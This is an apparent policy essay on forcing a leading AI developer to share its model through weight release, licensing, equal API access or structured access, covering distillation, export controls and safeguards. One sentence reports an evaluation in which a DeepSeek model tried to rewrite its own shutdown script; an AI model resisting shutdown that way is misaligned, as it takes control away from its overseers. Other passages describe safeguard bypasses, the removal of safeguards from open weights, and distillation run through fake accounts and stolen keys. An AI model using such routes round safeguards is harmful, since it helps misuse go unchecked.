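The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, and researchers struggle to establish even how widely people use it. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and thousands of open text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These generators are not frontier models, so their misuse is weak evidence about whether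 open frontier models would help people build weapons or hack, but their developers cannot recall them either.

Governments also lose much of their control when weights are released. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Axios traced the order to a security vulnerability that the White House had flagged, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

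If the weights had been public, the order would have had little effect on anyone who already had a copy. That is a serious drawback if the vulnerability was as dangerous as the White House thought. But a business with its own copy would have kept working during those three weeks, while Anthropic's customers had to find another supplier.

US export controls have generally not applied to published material. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before companies had to comply. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Controls on chips, an obvious candidate, restrict who can train a frontier model much more than who can run one, since running Kimi K3 for a single user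 takes a few dozen chips at most. An American law that forced publication would defeat any American controls on exporting the same weights.

Banning the use of a model after its weights are published would mostly affect people who obey the law. In July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Dario Amodei objected in Anthropic's statement that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". If a government forced a release and later regretted it, a ban could likewise take the model away from the rivals the release was meant to help, but not from criminals.

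### Licensing weights to a few rivals

A licence to a few rivals avoids most of these losses. The contract can require each rival to keep the safeguards in place, check its customers and protect the weights from theft. Each licensee runs the model on its own servers, so the incumbent cannot technically cut it off, but the law would also have to limit the incumbent's right to end the contract. The arrangement is practical, since Microsoft has run OpenAI's closed models in its own data centres under licence for years.

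The main added risk is that someone steals or leaks the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer leaked weights from the French developer Mistral online, according to Mistral's chief executive. Both companies treated those models fairly casually, and a licensee under a legal duty would presumably take more care.

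The risk of losing the weights grows with the number of companies that hold them. If, for illustration, each company has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, and the chances are independent, the risk that at least one does is 2% with one holder and about 11% with six. In practice the least careful licensee probably accounts for most of the risk, so a regulator would do better to set a high security standard than to argue over whether to allow four licensees or five.

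The consequences of losing control of a model's weights depend on who obtains them. If a leaker posts them publicly, the result is the same as a public release, except that nobody has prepared for it. If a foreign intelligence service steals them, it will probably keep them to itself. Such a theft would be grave for national security, but it would not give ordinary criminals access to the model.

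Rivals without a licence gain much less from licensing than they would from publication of the weights. A licensee needs enough chips to serve the public and enough money to protect the weights, so the likely candidates are already large companies. Customers could choose among several suppliers of the same model, and the incumbent couldn't cut off their access to it. But a startup would depend on the licensees instead of the incumbent, and would be little better off if they chose not to compete on price.

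### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it to cause harm. Its researchers gave the model extra training to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security, then compared the result with other models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger protections.

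The researchers also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of the time. They concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model's weights.

Testing a deliberately altered model was an improvement, because a developer that tests only the version trained to refuse harmful requests learns little about what others could do with the weights. The result still depends on how well the researchers brought out the model's dangerous abilities. If someone finds a better method in 2027, it will work on copies downloaded in 2025.

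The study is also a poor precedent for forced release. OpenAI could easily justify releasing gpt-oss because it was weaker than a closed model the company considered acceptable and close in capability to open models already available. An incumbent whose rivals cannot catch up would be releasing a model stronger than any open model or any closed model already considered acceptable, so the same comparisons would count against release.

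### How far open models trail closed ones

The added risk from a forced release and its benefit to rivals both depend on how far open models trail closed ones. If the lag is six months, rivals gain only a six-month improvement over what they could already download.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The UK AI Security Institute has estimated how far open models in general trail the frontier (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The most careful estimate of Kimi K3's overall lag in months is an informal one by the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*. Two other assessments compare Kimi K3 with closed models in particular fields: The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms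 Fable 5 in frontend code* and a joint government study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Field | Open model | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Overall | Open models in general | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 | The Decoder |
| Overall | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |
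| Website and interface code | Kimi K3 | None: first place in a ranking by human preference | The Decoder |
| Expert mathematics | Kimi K3 | Large, but no estimate in months: about 39% against close to 90% | The Decoder |
| Cyber | Kimi K3 | Large, but no estimate in months | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Biology, autonomy | None | No published estimate | |

The uneven results explain why people disagreed sharply about Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, and some comparisons support this. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 came out only 49 days after Opus 4.8, which it beat on several measures, and 37 days after Fable 5. But scaling01 thinks such benchmarks overstate how far Kimi K3 has caught up, and the mathematics scores support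 this.

The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind the frontier can complete tasks only about a third as long. All these estimates compare open models with the closed models that companies have released. The lag behind the models that leading developers use internally is probably longer.

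The joint government study is the most useful for judging misuse. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and asked them to write exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is letting an attacker run any code they choose. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

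In a second test, the models had to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

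The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker may find the weaker open model more useful than a stronger closed one that refuses. Moonshot's release noticeably improved the cyber help that anyone could download, although the best closed models remained well ahead.

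### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 set off a political dispute in Washington. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). In a July 24 letter, posted on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of technology companies urged the government not to restrict open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3.

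The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that wider access lets more people find and fix weaknesses. They conceded that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

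Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. In his reply, which Anthropic published the following Monday, Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and he described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He objected to open models with dangerous capabilities because developers cannot easily monitor them or keep safeguards in place, and cannot withdraw them after release. He also disputed the claim about defense, mainly because biological defense is slow. He proposed tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

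The signatories' claim about competition is strongest for ordinary work. Kimi K3's price and first place in interface code gave many customers a real alternative, and Amodei accepted that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The claim is weaker at the frontier. A company that needed expert mathematics could not have replaced the best closed models with Kimi K3 in July, and downloading open weights would not have enabled it to train a better model.

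Some evidence supports the claim about defense. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack. But one case doesn't establish that defenders gain more than attackers, and many large defenders can already get stronger closed models. The benefit is greatest for defenders who can't get those models, must keep data on their own machines, or would lose access in a shutdown like the one in June.

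The signatories also suggested that openness may be one of the best routes to safety, because outsiders can examine a model and find its faults. Casper and colleagues note that outside researchers have used DeepSeek's R1 for independent safety work. But a developer that learns of a fault in an open model can only publish a better version, which a criminal has no reason to switch to.

Amodei's point about recall is not really contested, since the signatories conceded it too. His argument about biology remains untested for Kimi K3, the model that started the dispute, because nobody appears to have published an evaluation of its biological capabilities. He proposed mandatory testing but acknowledged that it would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to take part.

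David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models, and controls on chips and distillation would hold back the Chinese companies that undercut it. But Amodei argued against a ban on open-weight models, which would have protected the company most directly. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, and both signed the letter after first holding back, so that dependence doesn't by itself determine a company's position.

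Many signatories had something to gain as well. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to them. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims against evidence, but they don't show that either side was wrong.

The signatories wanted the government to leave developers free to publish their models. Nobody in this dispute asked for forced release, and Google and OpenAI could sign without putting their best models online.

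### Ways to make a release safer

Developers can reduce the danger by filtering harmful material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, out of the training data. Models acquire most of their knowledge during the main stage of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, so a model that never learned the material is safer to release than one trained to refuse requests for it.

Casper and colleagues review the evidence, which is mixed. Several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons by filtering training data. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. OpenAI researchers found a form of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better on whole scientific fields than on narrow topics. It is unclear whether filtering can work for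 cyber, where attack and defense draw on the same knowledge. A determined recipient could try to teach the model what the developer left out, though this takes data and expertise.

Filtering training data is difficult to combine with a duty to share that begins only after a firm has pulled ahead. By then the firm has trained its model on unfiltered data, and it may have to repeat a very expensive training run to produce a filtered version. A government that wanted this protection would need to tell developers in advance that they might have to publish their weights.

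Modular training might solve that problem by concentrating hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the network, which the developer can leave out of the published version. One training run could then produce a full model for the developer's own servers and a safer one for release. Amodei described research by AE Studio and Anthropic on such strategies as promising for open weights, but gave no results. Even if the method works for virology, it would probably be much harder to apply to cyberattacks or AI research, where the dangerous skill is mostly ordinary programming.

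Before release, developers can also modify a model as a hostile user would and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer that chooses to publish its weights has a commercial reason to find the model safe enough. An incumbent required to share would have a reason to find it dangerous, since that might excuse it from publishing. An outside tester would be more credible in either case.

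### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek, a leading publisher of open weights, set out when it would withhold them. Its 12-page policy summary begins by reaffirming its commitment to open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will now approve online service and weight release separately, so a model safe enough to run on its servers may still not be available for download.

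DeepSeek rates each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, and assigns one of three levels in each area:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyze how close it comes to defined "red lines", reduce the risks, test it without external safeguards, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee.
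- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

The ratings matter because a model can be mediocre overall and still lead in one dangerous field. The test without external safeguards matters because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the provider's safeguards. In an evaluation published about a week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

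DeepSeek will also record how much each release adds to the risk, both individually and cumulatively, according to the Chinese journalist 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. In principle, this addresses the problem of a baseline that rises with every release. But the levels still depend on that baseline, so each time any developer publishes a stronger model, more of DeepSeek's models can qualify for L1.

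The policy has obvious gaps. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the strongest models, and appoints the committee that decides. By December 4 the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The policy's status is therefore unclear. Guancha also reports that Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish weights, have recently said they will reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models.

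Forced release contrasts sharply with DeepSeek's own rules. An incumbent whose lead is large enough to justify a duty to share would, almost by definition, have a model at L3 in most areas. DeepSeek supports open weights and benefits from its reputation for publishing them, but under its rules it would withhold such a model unless it could first document that the danger was acceptable.

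## Equal access through an API

A government that thinks weight release is too dangerous could instead order the incumbent to sell API access to everyone on equal terms. The incumbent could no longer favor its own products or refuse to serve a company that competes with them.

### What a neutrality rule would require

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, argue for such a rule. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules for internet providers in 2015. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that most AI startups build on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and that all three also sell their own applications. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models to companies that make coding tools, and competes with them through Claude Code. Customers paid more than $37 billion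 for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before.

Under the proposal, a model provider could not:

- discriminate unfairly between customers in price, speed or quality of service;
- slow down competitors while giving its own applications priority;
- cut off a customer because it competes with the provider in another market;
- use customers' data to build copies of their products.

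Equal prices are hard to define. Suppose a startup pays the provider $50 a month in API charges to serve a typical user, and the provider sells its own competing application for $40. Every outside company pays the same API price, yet none can match the provider's $40 price without losing money. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. To prevent it, a regulator would have to check that the provider could still make a profit on its application if it paid the API price too.

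Equal quality depends partly on timing. If a provider puts a new model into its own coding tool two months before offering it through the API, competitors spend those months selling a weaker product. A strict rule would require the provider to release the model in both places on the same day. Equal speed matters most when chips are scarce, because a provider that can't serve everyone at once has to decide who waits.

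Ramzanali and Wheeler don't set a notice period for cut-offs, but customers would need one. A company that changes models has to rewrite its instructions, retest its product and negotiate with a new supplier, which can take weeks. A rule might require 60 days' notice of cut-offs made for commercial reasons, but allow immediate suspension for suspected misuse if the supplier sent its evidence to a regulator within a few days.

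The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars designated large platforms from favoring their own products in certain ways. Ramzanali and Wheeler think its framework suits AI, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

### The Windsurf cut-off

In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after news reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, which had a popular coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Ramzanali and Wheeler recount that an Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival was acquiring. They describe the cut-off as a dominant supplier using a kill switch against a competitor.

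Windsurf survived the dispute. After OpenAI's purchase fell through, another startup, Cognition, bought the company that July, and Anthropic restored its access. Competition between suppliers had limited the damage, because Windsurf could still offer its users models from other developers. If Anthropic had held an unmatched lead, those models would all have been inferior.

The neutrality rule would probably have forbidden this cut-off, but a supplier could have a legitimate worry. If Windsurf had become part of OpenAI, it might have given OpenAI a large store of Claude's answers to programming problems, which are valuable for training a rival model. A regulator would have to decide whether to let a supplier act on that possibility or make it wait for evidence.

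### Competition that stops at the model

A neutrality rule would help companies that build applications. They could invest in a product with less fear that the supplier would slow it down or copy it once it succeeded, and customers would have a wider choice of coding tools or medical software. The rule would matter more as developers buy application companies. In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler expected SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, to acquire Cursor, the leading independent AI coding company. Cursor let users choose among many models, but common ownership would give it a reason to favor xAI's.

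None of these application companies could replace the model, because the supplier keeps the weights. Leading developers' terms of service also generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models. Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposal would leave that restriction in place, because the proposal protects customers that compete "in other areas" but not those building rival models.

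Rival developers would still benefit, because they could use the leader's model to write code and plan experiments. That might help them keep pace with a leader that uses AI to speed up its own research. But they would pay the leader for every request, and the leader could keep a stronger model for itself. A provider can also restrict this kind of use for everyone, as Anthropic does with some AI development work on Fable 5.

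### Safeguards that remain, and where they fail

Under equal access, the supplier can still filter requests, keep logs, check who its customers are and withdraw access.

Filters work best on plainly dangerous requests. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The company expected someone to find one eventually, and suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant.

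Filters do worse when each request looks innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The conversations read like ordinary role-play, and only someone who could see the whole operation could detect the fraud.

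A supplier can use logs to compare many conversations and accounts, which helps it find such operations. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and acknowledges that this is a real disadvantage with customers. The same logs would also help a supplier copy a customer's product. A neutrality rule would therefore have to let safety staff but not product teams read the logs, and someone outside the company would have to check that product teams were kept out.

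Account checks often fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Thieves can also use a legitimate customer's account. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. State-linked researchers routinely evaded its access controls. Its filters worked well in the areas of biology they were designed to restrict, but a growing range of work outside those areas was valuable for both medicine and weapons.

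Withdrawing a user's access can slow an attacker, but it depends on account checks, because a banned user can return under another name. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards than the older models in its case studies. A duty to serve everyone would weaken these controls if the supplier had to accept customers before checking them, but it need not if the supplier can require the same proof of identity from every customer.

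### How distillation turns access into lasting capability

Someone who loses access to a model can keep some of its abilities through distillation. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer of the new model, known as the student, assembles a large set of questions and tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
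3. It removes poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest, piece by piece. This training changes the student's own weights.
4. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

After the third step, the teacher's owner can close every account, but this won't remove the abilities copied into the student. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, nobody can withdraw those abilities.

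Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that training datasets have typically contained about a million prompts. If each answer contains 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and the supplier charges $25 per million tokens, a million answers would cost $125,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. According to Lambert, good tasks are now often harder to obtain than good answers.

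### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. Google cited one involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Mahmood's written testimony describes a memo to a congressional committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Anthropic published counts of the exchanges (requests and answers) that it attributed to each company. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic's figures were much higher by September.

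| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
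| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The totals cover different lengths of time. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Alibaba's averages roughly 1.6 million if its campaign ran for the full three months.

Anthropic can see the requests but usually cannot see what a company does with the answers. It attributed the campaigns using technical records such as network addresses and account data, and said it had high confidence in the results. Some exchanges may not have been collected for training. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work, while also collecting exchanges for training.

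In July the White House also accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. On September 30 OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

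Fable 5 probably contributed little to Kimi K3, because Moonshot could have used it for only about 18 days before launching Kimi K3 on July 16. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, disabled it on June 12 and restored it on July 1. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher for Kimi K3. Older models are more likely sources, and Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mainly concerns its Opus models.

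China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on July 27, saying they lacked evidence and a legal basis. Its spokesperson pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and accused Washington of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions.

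Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

The charge of a double standard has some force. CyberScoop notes that American developers face lawsuits from writers and artists who say the companies illegally trained models on their work. But the ministry's general replies don't answer Anthropic's specific allegations about fake accounts and stolen credentials. Using these to get training material could be fraud even if the training technique is common.

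### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation can transfer reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, since better reasoning helps with almost every task. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer, so the student's developer would have to build its own.

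Filters on a teacher model can limit what a student model learns directly from it. Zhipu tried to distill Fable's cyber abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. So even if one supplier protects its own model, a developer can still distill the least protected model that is good enough.

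Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's weights, its training methods or the chips for large experiments. Lambert argues that the copied examples are only a start. The developer still has to create more data, select from it and carry out extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little experience, such as advanced physics. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and open models are now good enough teachers for many purposes.

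Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important, while the US agencies describe it as the core of Chinese development. The agencies and Anthropic have seen records of the traffic, but heavy traffic doesn't prove a large effect on the finished model. Even the White House said in its April memo that distilled models don't match the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Settling the question would require comparing Kimi K3 with a version trained without American outputs, which nobody outside the Chinese companies can do.

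### A ban on distillation protects incumbents too

A working ban would slow the spread of dangerous abilities and, by the same means, competitors. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that the American lead over foreign models was once 12 to 18 months. Distillation helped narrow it to 4 to 6 months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

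If those estimates are right, a perfect ban could add at most 6 to 14 months to the lead, and probably less, because distillation was only one cause of the narrowing. Defenders would have that extra time to fix software before an open model with similar cyber abilities appeared. Customers would also wait that much longer for a cheaper open-weight substitute that the incumbent can't switch off.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a rare example of a company that voluntarily gave up distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that abstaining slows a company down, though one company's decision can't show by how much.

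A ban would also need careful limits. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, said legitimate distillation is vital to open innovation, even as the administration accused Moonshot. A ban could cover only concealed campaigns that use fake accounts or stolen credentials, leaving researchers and companies free to distill models with permission.

Enforcement is difficult while each supplier sees only its own traffic. American developers have hesitated to cooperate because competitors that jointly refuse customers or delay products risk breaking antitrust law. A bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect them when they share information about distillation by China and three other countries, or coordinate delays to reduce security risks. The companies would have to prove they acted in good faith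 and solely to address those risks, and to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay.

Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors helped develop the proposal behind it. They think the conditions make abuse very unlikely. But the bill would let the leading suppliers cooperate against companies that compete with them, so its effect on competition would depend on how closely the Justice Department and the courts examined the suppliers' reasons.

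A government that cared most about competition could instead strike out contract terms that forbid distillation. Equal access would then become a slow and partial form of weight release, because rivals would gain lasting abilities of their own without the incumbent's safeguards. Limiting distillation to ordinary commercial subjects would only partly reduce the risk if, as Anthropic found, dangerous abilities can improve along with general reasoning.

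### The export order of June 2026

Governments can also end access, as the US Commerce Department did with its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. The order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day, but its older models stayed available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

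The letter cited national security without giving details. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it, and Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon's chief executive told the government. David Sacks, defending the administration in a statement that thezvi quotes, said that officials had first asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. In Sacks' view, if the safeguards failed, people who should not have Mythos' advanced cyber abilities would get access to them.

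Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. The demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

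On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users then complained of new restrictions on coding and basic biology questions.

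The order's legal basis remains uncertain. US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner as an export, but a customer who uses an API receives answers and never sees the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, suggests that the government might point to distillation to argue that access amounts to release. It calls this argument doubtful, partly because the rules do not treat potential access alone as a release. If courts accepted the argument, the government could require a licence for foreign access to almost any frontier model it considered dangerous.

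Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that no review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). A neutrality rule would not have helped Anthropic's customers, since the company cut them all off alike. To protect them, a law would also have to limit the government's power, for example by requiring notice, published reasons and a quick appeal except in an emergency.

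## Structured access for vetted users

A government could order the incumbent to open its model's most sensitive functions only to vetted users, rather than giving every customer equal access, while the weights stay on its servers. Developers already run structured-access programs voluntarily, mostly for people who defend software against attack. These programs do little for rival developers, and the company that owns the model usually decides who gets access.

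### Where the idea came from

OpenAI tried an early form of structured access in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use for disinformation. The company published versions of the model in phases and shared it with selected partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI. OpenAI ended the restriction that November by publishing the full weights.

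Toby Shevlane, then an AI governance researcher at Oxford, named and developed the broader idea in a 2022 paper, *Structured Access*. He proposed that developers let people use AI systems through the cloud instead of giving them the software. Developers would restrict dangerous uses and stop users from getting around the restrictions by altering or copying the model. Shevlane's term also covered ordinary APIs. The programs of 2026 go further by checking each user and giving different users different functions.

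### How a user gets in

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the process in detail:

1. An administrator applies for the whole organization and describes its security work. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier.
2. Anthropic checks identity and purpose. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. A company's own "red team", which attacks its systems to test them, must also show evidence of its skills and confirm that someone in authority approves each test in advance.
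3. Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards to suit the user's tier. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place.
4. Anthropic normally retains the user's data so that it can look for misuse.
5. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A stricter program could also make every grant expire, so that users had to qualify again.

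| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

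Depending on its access tier, a security team could pass OpenAI's checks and still get almost no help with writing an exploit. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a specialized OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing. The version for defenders in the lower of the company's two tiers responded to 2%, and its ordinary model responded to 1.5%.

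### Project Glasswing

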